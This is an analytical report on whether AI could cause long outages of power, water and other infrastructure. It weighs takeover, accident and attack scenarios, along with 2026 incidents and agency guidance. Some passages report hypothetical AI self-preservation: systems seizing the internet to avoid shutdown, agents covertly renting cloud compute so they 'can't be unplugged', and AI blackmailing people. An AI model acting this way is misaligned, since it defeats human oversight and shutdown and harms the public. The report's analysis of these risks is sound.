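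In Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, Russell imagined that AI systems shut down American air traffic control for several weeks and that the public then demanded an end to them. To avoid being shut down, the systems might take over the internet. People could then get rid of them only by shutting down the internet themselves, which Russell said would cost tens of trillions of dollars, collapse supply chains and lead to food riots.

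In that scenario, humans, not the AI, would cut off the internet. The AI would keep the infrastructure running and benefit because people also depend on it. So its need for electricity and data centres would not protect anyone, and might even explain why it seized the network. But Russell assumes that the AI could take control of the whole internet, which Dhamani considers nearly impossible. People might also be able to isolate the affected data centres without shutting down everything else.

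To resist a shutdown, an AI system would also need somewhere to run that its developer does not control. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technologies, told the Associated Press that an agent could contact a cloud company and arrange to run on its computers, either paying for the service itself or running at the expense of a customer who did not know it was there. "They can't unplug you," he said. The agent could then spread by hacking more hardware or by acquiring money such as Bitcoin. Patri Friedman, an investor, told the New York Post that an AI could pose as a human and hire or blackmail people to do physical jobs for it.

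The July agents ran code on computers outside OpenAI. That is only a first step towards what Aguirre describes, because running some code on a server is much easier than moving a large model there and keeping it running. Thickstun called the idea of models popping up all over the world "completely unrealistic" for now, because so few data centres could host them. The shortage of suitable hardware also means defenders would have few places to search. This shortage would matter less if much smaller models became equally capable.

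Aguirre said an AI system might have no clear reason to hack a hospital, and found it easier to imagine a human adversary using AI to attack critical infrastructure for ransom or geopolitical ends. But an agent that needed money to pay for its computers could have the same reason as a criminal to hold a water company to ransom. It would still gain nothing by destroying services it relied on, so a local or temporary outage would be more likely than a national one.

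### Disruption as a side effect

An AI system that has nothing to gain from an outage can also cause one by mistake while carrying out a task, if it has access to the service's controls. Paul Nakasone, the former head of Cyber Command, described a plausible example to Axios, in which a state breaks into systems critical to food or water supplies, loses control of its AI agent there, and causes an outage by accident.

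States already practice pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a system in peacetime so that they can disrupt it in a later conflict. The Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure look like an example. If a state left an AI agent to maintain that access, the agent might restart the wrong device or overload an old controller. Its operators might not notice for days, as OpenAI did not in July. Once they noticed, they could not warn the utility without admitting to the intrusion.

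Nobody has reported an outage that an AI system caused on its own. The nearest parallel is Anthropic's incidents, in which its models carried out an exercise on the systems of real organisations. A model that was similarly confused inside a waterworks could stop the pumps. The outage would probably affect only that waterworks, and staff might be able to take over by hand. But if a state had placed copies of the same agent in many utilities, all the copies could make the same error.

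Gary Rivlin, the author of a book on the AI industry, told the New York Post he worries that an AI without common sense might stupidly drain all the water because it did not understand what any human would. Today's models may foresee obvious consequences better than he fears, but they can still lack information about a particular site that its engineers know by heart.

AI's dependence on infrastructure offers no protection against accidents of this kind. Even an agent that reliably avoided actions it recognised as harmful to the grid or its data centre could fail to recognise one, and it does not need a small town's water supply to keep running. Misra and Guerrero-Saade blame poor training and lax security, but this is not reassuring here because those are the most likely causes of such an accident.

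The slower loss of control that Russell describes would make it even easier for these accidents to happen. He told NDTV that people are handing over more and more of the operations of civilisation to machines. A utility that did this would give its AI system the access that a foreign state now has to break in to get.

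## The case that accidents are likelier than attacks

A utility that lets AI run its equipment could also lose service through an ordinary mistake, such as an engineer mistyping a setting.

Accidents and bad weather already cause far more outages than hackers do, but most of those outages are short and have nothing to do with AI. An attacker, unlike a faulty update, can also choose the worst moment and interfere with repairs. Accidents are therefore more likely than attacks to cause an outage, but not necessarily one that lasts for weeks. AI could cause more accidental outages by operating equipment badly, forcing engineers to fix software in a hurry, making many utilities depend on one supplier, or using so much electricity that grids run short.

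### Faulty AI in control systems

In February 2026 the research company Gartner (2026) predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its analyst Wam Voster thought the next great failure might come from "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal".

Gartner gives the example of a power grid model that misclassifies demand as instability. If millions of people turned on their heating on a cold evening, the grid's frequency would dip a little, and generators would normally increase their output. A model with a wrongly set threshold might instead classify the dip as the start of a collapse, and disconnect some customers or cut one region off from its neighbours. People would then lose power that the generators could have supplied.

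Gartner's example ends there, but the false alarm could go on to cause a cascading blackout. Cutting off too many customers leaves more generation than consumption, which pushes the frequency up, and generators disconnect to protect themselves if it rises too far.

The trade publication CybersecAsia objected that the prediction appeared in a press release and not in a study with a published method. Gartner gave no probability and referred its clients to a separate report for more. It did not say how large or how long the shutdown would be, so a few hours' stoppage at one important power station in any G20 member might arguably make the prediction come true.

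CybersecAsia also said such predictions exaggerate AI's role and overlook the poorly managed automation around it. Darren Guccione, who runs the security firm Keeper Security, pointed to the accounts that programs use to log in to other programs. If those accounts are badly managed, one wrong setting can affect many systems. His company sells software for managing such accounts, but his point is sensible. Gartner would probably accept most of it, since Voster's own examples are human errors.

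CybersecAsia's historical example is weaker support for the accident theory because it began with an attack. In 2021, after ransomware hit the office computers of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel in the United States, the operators shut the pipeline down as a precaution while they worked out how far the problem had spread. Staff at a utility with a malfunctioning AI system might do the same.

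A more serious problem with the prediction is that most grid operators don't appear to give AI the authority to balance generation and consumption in real time. Gartner states that modern power networks rely on AI to do this.

### What AI controls today

In the surveys that CSIS cites, 70 per cent of grid operators used AI to plan and manage their equipment, about three times the share that used it in daily operations. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, similarly found that the industry was still cautious about letting AI run any part of the grid by itself.

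There are exceptions. Entergy Louisiana uses AI to analyse smart meter data, predict which local transformers are about to fail, and reroute power automatically. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes without power, or about 90 minutes per outage. Utilities in regions such as California use AI to detect fire risks near power lines, and the system can switch a line off in response to a warning. A false alarm would black out the homes on that line. California's grid operator, which covers a much larger area, is testing AI in a more limited role, helping staff get through outage reports.

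In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US signals intelligence agency, published advice on AI in operational technology (OT) for sites such as waterworks and grids (NSA, 2025). *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, led by CISA and Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), describes some newer programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that run small AI models to spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. More often, AI warns staff that a machine may need attention. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, typically stay on the office network. AI therefore has some direct control of equipment, but its tasks there are narrow.

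The agencies advise operators to:

- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision;
- make sure that every process can go back to conventional automation or manual control;
- keep large language models away from safety decisions;
- test AI away from live equipment first;
- keep staff in practice at running the plant without AI.

In 2026, Gartner advised giving authorised staff a way to override the AI, testing changes on a detailed simulation of the plant, and being able to undo them. This advice isn't binding, and Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the American electricity industry. They expected rules to lag behind its use. Japan, by contrast, classifies AI in infrastructure as high-risk and requires audits, according to CybersecAsia.

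A person has time to approve a forecast of tomorrow's demand, but not a decision to shed load within 25 seconds, as in San Diego in 2011. If operators followed the agencies' advice strictly, they would keep AI out of the fastest controls and use conventional equipment there. Stewart and colleagues describe a compromise in which an AI model proposes an action and a separate program checks it against the physics of the grid. This check might well catch Voster's misplaced decimal.

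For now, a mistake by AI in a control system would probably affect a neighbourhood or a single utility for several hours, and staff could end it by switching the model off. If a grid operator gave AI much more authority, a mistake could affect a whole region. Recovery would be much harder if that mistake damaged equipment or set off a cascading blackout. Cascading blackouts can happen without an attacker, as one did in Spain and Portugal in 2025. Gartner's date looks early for a national blackout, but not for a smaller failure.

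### Hurried repairs

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software, so companies have many more to fix, and the fixes (patches) can cause failures. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to a count by the security firm Qualys reported in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security said that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on.

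The disruptions that prompted speculation about a superintelligence happened in the same month. Protos' *LIVE* (2026), a running news report, and Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* agree on the main events. They differ on some of the days and on whether Microsoft's outage lasted slightly less or more than 24 hours.

| Organisation | What happened | Cause given |
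|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and other services failed for about a day, with complaints from more than 90 countries | A hidden software bug that left most of the service's gateway servers unresponsive |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation authority | A nationwide halt to departures; airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights in one day | A router that a contractor had installed (the main suspect) |
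| NSA | A classified internal network ran badly | Trouble during scheduled maintenance |

American officials did not agree on a common cause. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate's intelligence committee, thought organisations had rushed to fix flaws, sometimes installing several updates at once. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said patching was at times causing short-term disruption. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, only suspected that patches had caused the NSA's trouble. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a congressional committee there was no indication so far that the outages were related.

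Hurried patches could plausibly explain some of the three failures, but nobody has publicly confirmed that they caused any of them. Head Topics' *Wall Street and NSA Reveal Tech Outages Caused by Rapid AI-Patched Security* relayed a claim from anonymous sources that bank executives and NSA officials privately told lawmakers that patching was to blame. That is thin evidence, and the causes in the table fit the theory only loosely. Installing a router isn't a software patch. Microsoft's bug already existed, though a recent change could have triggered it. The NSA's maintenance was scheduled, which doesn't sound like an emergency, though it may have included urgent patches.

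Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, expected the risk to last for months. He told CBS News that when companies have too little time to test changes, especially on old systems, "you do increase the risk of something going wrong", according to *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months*, a repost by seemorerocks (2026). Microsoft benefits from an explanation that spreads the blame across the industry, but the claim that less testing leads to more mistakes is hard to dispute.

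None of the three failures stopped electricity, water or food. Microsoft's customers lost email and online meetings, but their internet connections kept working. A rushed patch is less likely to stop a pump than an email server, because utilities patch OT slowly and only after testing. Slow patching also leaves old flaws open to attackers. If fear of AI-assisted attacks makes utilities patch as fast as office IT departments, they will lower the risk of attacks but raise the risk of accidents.

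Utilities may not have to patch every flaw that quickly. Attackers were known to have exploited only 1,363 of the about 100,000 flaws that became public in 2026, according to Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck. That is less than 1.4 per cent. A utility that could tell which flaws mattered could take longer to patch most of the others.

A bad patch to a cloud service can affect customers around the world, but engineers can usually restore the earlier version within hours or a day or two. Recovery takes much longer if the patch stops customers' own computers from starting.

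### Dependence on a few suppliers

On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected. This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but the disruption was disproportionately large because many of them belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and other large organisations.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many machines could no longer start properly, so they could not receive the correction over the internet, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Six days after the failure, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said that more than 97 per cent of the Windows machines running its software were back online. If the remaining 3 per cent is a share of the 8.5 million, up to about 250,000 were still out of action. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights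 over five days.

AI did not cause the failure, and the failure did not lead to widespread losses of power or water. But AI could increase the number of suppliers whose mistakes affect thousands of organisations at once. Stewart and colleagues note that smaller utilities often buy finished products because they cannot afford to develop their own, and have little leverage to ask for changes. Itron, which makes smart meters, is adding AI hardware to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. The planned uses include forecasting local demand and adjusting voltage. If a faulty model caused the same voltage error in a large share of those devices, the effect would be much wider than that of a mistake at one utility.

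Several services can also depend on the same supplier without their customers realising it. Microsoft's outage in November broke some of the links that feed data into OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI services. A utility that used one of those services to organise repairs could lose its AI assistant and its email on the same day.

Of these accidents, a supplier's mistake could affect the most places, and it could be slow to reverse. A small water company might have dozens of unstaffed pumping stations and only a few technicians to visit them. Some stations would keep running on simpler controls, and staff could operate others by hand. Suppliers can also limit the damage by sending each update to a small group of customers first, as CrowdStrike began to do after 2024. But this takes longer, and there is pressure to patch quickly.

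### AI's own electricity use

AI can strain a grid without controlling any part of it, because the data centres that run AI models use so much electricity. CSIS forecasts that American data-centre demand will grow from 4 gigawatts to 84 by 2030, although the 4-gigawatt figure is so low that it probably covers only AI data centres.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grids of the United States and much of Canada, also expects electricity demand to grow rapidly. In its 2025 long-term assessment, it forecast that peak summer demand would rise by 224 gigawatts over ten years, mostly because of data centres. A year earlier, it had forecast a rise of 132 gigawatts. NERC found that 13 of the 23 areas it assessed could have trouble meeting demand at some point in the decade.

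Operators usually have some warning of this kind of shortage because it is most likely during extreme heat or cold. They first draw on reserves and ask large customers to use less. If that isn't enough, they cut power to groups of homes and businesses in turn, usually for about an hour each. During the 2021 Texas storm, the shortage was so severe that many people had no power for days.

Each outage is easy to reverse once demand falls, but the shortage behind it is hard to fix. According to CSIS, a new power project typically takes about five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating. The quickest remedy may be for data centres to use less power at critical times. Research cited by CSIS suggests that this flexibility could allow up to 100 gigawatts of data centres to connect to the grid with little new generation.

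Data centres can also cause the opposite problem by disconnecting all at once. According to NERC's review, a fault on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States on 10 July 2024 caused six brief voltage disturbances in 82 seconds. Nearby data centres have equipment that protects their computers by switching to backup power when the grid's voltage is unsteady. Much of it switched over at about the same time, cutting demand on the grid by roughly 1,500 megawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces.

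The grid suddenly had too much generation, so frequency and voltage rose. Operators brought the voltage back down, and no blackout followed. As the industry grows, a much larger group of data centres could disconnect in the same way, and generators might then shut down to avoid damage. Stewart and colleagues add that computing demand depends on what users and AI systems are doing, not on the weather or the time of day, so operators cannot forecast it in the usual way.

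A sudden disconnection of data centres could affect a large part of a grid within seconds. If the grid stays up, operators can correct the imbalance in minutes or hours, but if it collapses, they have to restart it without outside power, which is called a black start. Stricter rules on how data centres respond to voltage dips would make a collapse less likely, and could be introduced faster than new power stations, which take years to build.

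### Switching AI off

Operators can undo some of these accidents by switching the AI off, but only if something else can do its work. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said at an Axios event in San Francisco on 3 December 2026 that the world is coming to rely on AI to protect financial systems and electricity grids, and that it is a misconception that such systems have an "off switch". He warned that shutting them off could cut power to hospitals or disable a country's cyber defences (Bragg, 2026, *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality*).

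In September Gates had said that AI was not out of control and that people could still switch computers off, according to Financial Express' *Bill Gates warns of ‘billion deaths’ as godfather of AI says AI*. The two statements are compatible because staff can always cut the power to a computer but may be unable to run the hospital or the grid without it.

Gates was describing the future more than the present. Today, a grid operator that uses AI only for advice can go back to its older forecasts. That will become harder if utilities retire the older systems and the people who know how to work without AI leave. Gartner's override would then stop a faulty model without restoring the service. The agencies' advice to keep a working fallback and practise using it addresses this problem, but following it costs money every year and brings no visible benefit until something fails.

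If AI that defends a water company's network malfunctioned and began blocking the company's own control signals, staff might have to switch it off to get the pumps running again. The company would also be easier to attack until they replaced it.

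## The case that the danger is serious but local and short

Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, thinks cyberattacks are less serious than people like to imagine but worse than most realise. He was speaking to the Financial Times for a November 2026 report, which the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 summarised. Lee and many other security specialists think the theoretical catastrophes that AI leaders warn about distract from the attacks that states and criminals already carry out with AI's help.

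Past attacks and the way utilities are built suggest that most outages will affect one place and end within hours or days. Lee's own outlook is gloomier, because he believes defenders could win but won't.

### What attackers do now

Charl van der Walt, head of security research at Orange Cyberdefense, tracks cyber extortion, in which hackers steal data to sell it or demand a ransom. He counted about 1,500 incidents in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, so the monthly rate rose by about 40 per cent from 2025 to 2026. Some attackers may have used AI tools, but he found no attack that AI had carried out automatically. He thinks AI reveals security problems rather than creating them.

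Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who stopped the WannaCry virus in 2017, thinks most attackers have little need for the most advanced AI. They mainly use tools such as ChatGPT for phishing, or tricking people into giving away their login details. If that gets them in for free, they have no reason to spend time and money developing a zero-day, a way to exploit a software flaw that its maker has had no time to fix. Hutchins makes an exception for leading states such as China, Russia and the United States, which he suspects of stockpiling zero-days. Outsiders see only the ones they use.

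Attacks that affect physical equipment are rare. The security company Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. That is less than 1 per cent of van der Walt's total for the same year, though the two companies count different things. The security firm Kaspersky reviewed about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026 and found that only a handful reached machinery, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). One destroyed the refrigeration compressors at an Israeli food producer. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, but the damage was confined to that company.

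### Why outages might stay small

For decades, attacks on industrial equipment took a lot of work because the equipment varied so much. Lee said in Cyber Daily's *OT overload* (2026) that a processing unit at an oil and gas facility has almost nothing in common with an electric substation or a self-driving mining truck. Attackers had to tailor their work to each kind of site. The United States and Israel spent years preparing to use the Stuxnet virus against Iran's nuclear programme, and built a physical replica of the Iranian centrifuge systems to test it on.

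The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If a skilled team needed a week to break into each one, it would need more than 900 years to break into them all. Attackers could do a lot of damage by attacking only the largest systems, but those are more likely to have security staff.

But Lee also thinks this variety has shrunk. The digital parts of industrial equipment have become "very homogenous", he said, and in 2021 a hacking toolkit called Pipedream emerged that could work across industries. Pumps and substations still work in physically different ways, so wrecking one would teach an attacker little about how to wreck the other. But an attacker who only wants to stop them may be able to disable the same model of controller in both.

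A hacked controller is less likely to cause a long outage if staff can work without it. In November 2023, hackers took over a controller at a water pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, which serves two townships. The operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand, according to Nathan Hammer, a newsletter writer who reviewed official records of such attacks. Two months later, hackers got into a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. Hammer found no cyberattack that had blacked out the American grid or sent contaminated water to an American tap.

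Working by hand takes people, and remote connections have let utilities employ fewer of them. Hammer gives the example of a two-person crew running a plant that used to need six. Two people might run it by hand for a weekend, but probably not for a month. Operators also need to know what the equipment is doing. In 2020 an American gas pipeline company shut down for about two days after ransomware locked its operators' screens, even though the attackers never touched the controllers.

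Physical protection can stop an attack from becoming a disaster, but it doesn't always keep the service running. In 2017, hackers linked to Russia targeted the safety systems of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Adevărul reported that they could have caused a major accident, but their malicious software unexpectedly shut the plant down. At a power station or waterworks, a shutdown like that would protect the staff and machinery but cut off customers' supply. The outage would still be shorter than if the machinery had been destroyed, because engineers can restart equipment much sooner than they can replace it.

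These defences also force an attacker to repeat the work at each site, unless many sites share a weakness, as the French supermarkets did.

### The subversive trilemma

States with skilled hackers also have to keep their operations secret. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, compares hacking to older kinds of subversion, such as placing a spy in a factory. Hackers and spies both secretly exploit weaknesses in a system that someone else designed. They have to find a weakness, get in, gain control and keep it until they have done the damage. If the victim discovers them, the operation usually fails.

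Maschmeyer argues that this need for secrecy forces attackers to trade off three things:

- **speed**, the time from the start of an operation to its effects;
- **intensity**, which covers both how badly the operation harms each target and how many targets it reaches;
- **control**, over the system they have entered and over what happens when they tamper with it.

All else being equal, attackers who gain speed, scale or control tend to lose some of the other two. Attackers who hurry have less time to learn how a system works, so they make more mistakes. If they enter more systems, a victim is more likely to notice. Better control takes longer preparation and often means choosing fewer targets. Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion* describes the usual result as "too slow, too weak, and too volatile" to have strategic value. Maschmeyer allows for exceptions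 when hackers are both exceptionally skilled and lucky.

He tested the theory on five cyber operations against Ukraine, using interviews, leaked documents and technical reports. Two were attacks on the power grid by Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence. The 2015 attack took 19 months of work and caused a six-hour outage. The 2016 attack took 31 months and aimed for more severe effects, but it only partly worked, and the Ukrainians reversed its effects within 75 minutes.

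Maschmeyer rates the strategic value of both attacks as negligible, meaning that they did little for Russia's political goals or its power relative to Ukraine's. His rating doesn't measure how much harm they did. An outage that achieves nothing for the attacker can still endanger people who depend on medical equipment.

Thomas Rid questioned the usefulness of hacking in warfare in his book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013). He could be right about war even if hackers often cut off towns' water.

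Jason Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that Maschmeyer had ignored several key factors when he concluded that cyber operations have limited use. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that every cyber operation relies on secret exploitation and so faces the trade-off. But some operations need much less secrecy than others. For example, hackers don't need months of hidden preparation to enter an internet-connected refrigeration controller that still has its default password.

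Of the three, AI would most clearly improve speed. Hackers spend much of their preparation time studying unfamiliar systems and writing code, and AI can do both quickly. AI could also let hackers attack more targets, because many copies of an AI agent can work at once. But each extra intrusion gives defenders another chance to notice and warn others.

Control looks harder to improve. Nobody can be sure how a particular pump or breaker will respond without testing it, and a test on live equipment might reveal the intruder. AI agents can also be unreliable. When hackers used Anthropic's Claude for espionage in 2025, it sometimes invented login details, according to Anthropic's account, which Hammer cites. In July, OpenAI's agents did things their developers had not intended.

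However, the trade-off holds only if all else is equal, and AI changes what attackers can do with the same time and money. A team that saved a year on studying a grid's computers could spend part of that year building a replica to test its attack on. It would still have to trade speed, intensity and control against each other, but it might get more of all three than Sandworm did.

Other attackers may not care about control. The NotPetya virus, which Maschmeyer also studied, took six months to develop and was aimed at Ukraine, but it spread to other countries and caused about $10 billion in damage. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that his reasonable worst case was an accidental, out-of-control attack of this kind, made much stronger by AI. He imagined ambulances turning back and shops unable to take payments. Such an attack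 would not be local, though it would mostly affect business computers and might leave the power and water on.

### More outages, and possible deaths

People who hold this calmer view still expect the danger to grow. Lee is confident that attacks on operational technology (OT) will kill people. He agrees with Amodei that people may die, but for different reasons. Attackers can now use language models to read equipment manuals and study past industrial accidents. Lee also thinks Russian hacking groups could attack on a larger scale if they fed a model everything they had learned from attacking Ukraine. Many companies left their equipment poorly protected because attacking it was so complicated. Once it becomes easier, there may be little else to stop an attacker.

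The number of capable attackers had started to grow before AI agents became widely available. In 2024, Dragos found evidence that states were sharing knowledge of operational technology (OT) with activists and criminals. These groups may attack even when a state might hold back for fear of retaliation.

Small outages could also last longer if many happened at once. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) carried a Reuters survey of 16 companies, most of which reported dramatic increases in breaches in October. On 29 October the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. The clients it described were companies with stolen data or ransom demands. A waterworks might get priority over them, but if 50 needed help on the same day, some would have to wait.

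### A record made by human attackers

The biggest weakness in this case is that it relies on a record of attacks that were nearly all carried out by humans. In Transformer's 2025 article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of GovAI said that cyberattacks had historically done fairly little damage. NotPetya may have been the costliest ever, and other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That was a sensible starting point for a forecast, but those attacks came from people who had limited time and wanted to be paid. The security expert Bruce Schneier wasn't worried either, though he said nobody yet knew how AI would affect the balance between attackers and defenders.

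Newer evidence is less comforting. Van der Walt's nine-month period ended in September, just before the surge that Reuters described. Cisco handled more than twice as many incidents in October as in an average month of 2026. David Kennedy, a former hacker for the NSA, described an attack in which more than 30 AI agents took 14 minutes to overwhelm a company's defences, steal its data and lock its files, according to the Greek news site Enikos. People started that attack, so it might not count as fully automated, but attackers can hit far more victims than before if a person only has to choose the victim.

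Lee seems to have become more worried. In January 2026 he told Cyber Daily that there was "a lot of hype" about AI cyber threats and that he was more concerned about companies adding AI and complex automation to their own plants. His company, Dragos, then studied the intrusion at the Mexican water utility. Its *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* warned that far more hackers specialise in office networks than in industrial equipment, and that AI could guide them from one to the other. By September, Dragos' *Frontier AI in OT Defense* (2026), the description of a webinar Lee gave, called AI the fastest shift yet in attacks on OT. Dragos sells protection for industrial equipment and benefits from such warnings, but it had the same interest in January, when Lee was playing the threat down.

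Cheap AI labour would weaken the argument from variety the most. If an AI agent took a week to break into each water system, 10,000 agents could break into all 50,000 systems in five weeks. This assumes that the agents would succeed as often as skilled people, which nobody has shown, and that defenders would not notice and respond in that time.

Manual operation and physical protection should hold up better, because a hand-operated valve works the same way whether the attacker is a person or a machine. But an AI agent can try again as soon as the staff reconnect the controller. The staff would have to fix the weakness first or keep working by hand, which a small utility might not have enough people to do for long.

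## Whether AI supplies the skill that attacks on industrial equipment need

Ten thousand AI agents could attack thousands of water systems at once only if each agent could do the work of a skilled intruder. The attacks and tests of 2026 suggest that AI can help find poorly protected controllers and write code that works on them. In simulations, AI agents can sometimes cause a lasting physical effect. Nobody has shown publicly that they can do this at a real plant with working safety systems and alert staff.

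### Why equipment was harder to attack than data

Someone who wants to stop a waterworks still has a lot to do after getting into its computers. They have to make the right machine operate incorrectly for long enough to matter, whereas a data thief only has to copy the files. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an intruder can change a value in a programmable logic controller (PLC) without achieving anything. The value may be unconnected to the physical process, the controller's own program may overwrite it, or the change may be too small to have a lasting effect.

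An attacker therefore has to understand the process well enough to know, for example, what happens to the water pressure if a particular pump stops. They also have to understand the equipment, because two manufacturers' controllers may represent the same pump differently. And they have to know how the safety systems and staff will respond. The hackers who accidentally shut down the Saudi petrochemical plant seem to have lacked some of this knowledge.

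Stuxnet is the usual example of how hard an attack on industrial equipment can be. Its makers spent years preparing and used a replica of the Iranian centrifuge systems to see what their code did to real machines. They could not have learned this reliably from manuals, and experimenting at the Iranian plant might have exposed them.

Stuxnet sets a very high standard for skill, though, because its makers wanted to do precise damage unnoticed at one of Iran's best-guarded sites. Someone who only wants to stop a pump at a poorly protected waterworks for an afternoon needs much less skill.

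The 2026 attack on the Israeli food producer was somewhere in between. According to Help Net Security, Kaspersky's review of that quarter found that the few attacks to reach machinery differed mainly in whether the attackers understood it well enough to break it. These attackers understood the refrigeration system well enough to destroy its compressors. The new compressors did not match the old ones, so engineers had to rework the whole system, which helps explain why the repair took most of a week. If the attackers had only switched the compressors off, staff could probably have restarted them the same day.

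If AI only helps people switch things off, there will be more short outages. Longer outages become more likely if it also helps them break equipment that is slow to replace.

### Attacks on exposed controllers in 2026

In April, six US agencies warned that a hacking group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the computers that control industrial equipment, in several critical sectors since at least March. The attacks interrupted operations and cost the victims money, according to the extract in Briefly's *Iran-linked hackers disrupt operations at US critical infrastructure sites*. A security firm found 5,219 controllers of one make exposed to the internet. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* lists water and energy systems and government facilities among the targets that spring.

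The attackers may not have needed AI for any of this. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* notes that suspected Iranian hackers have long studied American infrastructure, including how controllers like these work.

A much larger wave of attacks, on American water systems, began in late July. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes one in Braham, Minnesota. A water operator there found one Monday that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. The town asked its 1,700 or so residents to save water and drew on a storage tank while staff took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours.

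Other places had similar trouble. Maple Plain, also in Minnesota, briefly declared a state of emergency. In Clayton County, outside Atlanta, a pump station failed overnight and officials issued a brief boil-water notice. The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* reports that the attacks also caused flooding and low tap pressure. It cites a count of similar intrusions in at least 11 states besides Minnesota, while the FBI had confirmed intrusions in at least seven states in total.

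This attack hit a great many places but did little damage in each. Even if everyone in Braham had lost water for two hours, the outage would have totaled 3,400 person-hours. A hundred outages of that size would total 340,000 person-hours, about a ninth of the rough figure for the Ukrainian blackout of 2015. The real total could be higher, because some of the utilities serve far more people than Braham's does.

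The number of victims still surprised specialists. Robert Lee of Dragos told McLaughlin that he could not recall so many targets at once "with operational impact", and he knew of victims outside the water sector. But the attackers had chosen the easiest targets, devices that were open to the internet without extra protection, including some that still had their original passwords. The July attacks are therefore good evidence that someone can disrupt many small utilities in a few days. They tell us little about whether AI can supply advanced engineering skill, especially since it is not clear that the attackers used AI.

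Iran is the main suspect, but the public evidence is not conclusive. On 12 August, McLaughlin reported that the US government had not officially blamed anyone and that no Iranian group had claimed responsibility. An anonymous expert told her that intelligence linked the attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Later that month, The Next Web cited a CNBC report that three US agencies blamed Iran. CNBC may have been referring to the agencies' April warning, which was about earlier attacks.

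The four-day shutdown of the British power plant in July lasted much longer than the stoppage in Braham, but apparently no customers lost power. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) reports that the plant was a small generator and that the government said there was never a risk to the wider energy system. The Financial Times described it as a "peaker", a plant that runs only when the grid needs extra power. Many peakers run for just a few hours a week. A government source called the site "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's capacity.

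Ynetnews, citing the Telegraph, reported that staff spent the four days getting the plant working again. The attackers could have done something hard to reverse, or the staff could have taken their time, since a plant that rarely runs can stay off while they check every computer.

The government confirmed the incident but did not say who was responsible. The claim that the hackers were linked to Iran comes from newspapers, mainly the Telegraph. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Axios that he had "medium confidence" that the same group attacked the British plant and the American water systems. Neither the government nor its cyber security centre has explained how the attackers got in, so we can learn almost nothing about AI from the case.

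### What AI is known to have done

The best official evidence about AI's role is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a warning that five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued on 19 August. The agencies wrote that unnamed attackers had used AI to turn public information about a common family of controllers into working attack scripts. The attackers disguised the scripts as monitoring software and used them to read and change data in controllers that were out of date or poorly protected. The agencies thought AI had "dramatically" reduced the expertise and time needed to write such tools.

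The agencies did not report an outage. They judged that the attackers were studying particular sites, testing their tools and preparing to disrupt services later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, described the activity as mostly reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies did not say who was responsible, although TechInformed noted that they had blamed Iranian-affiliated hackers for the attacks they described in April.

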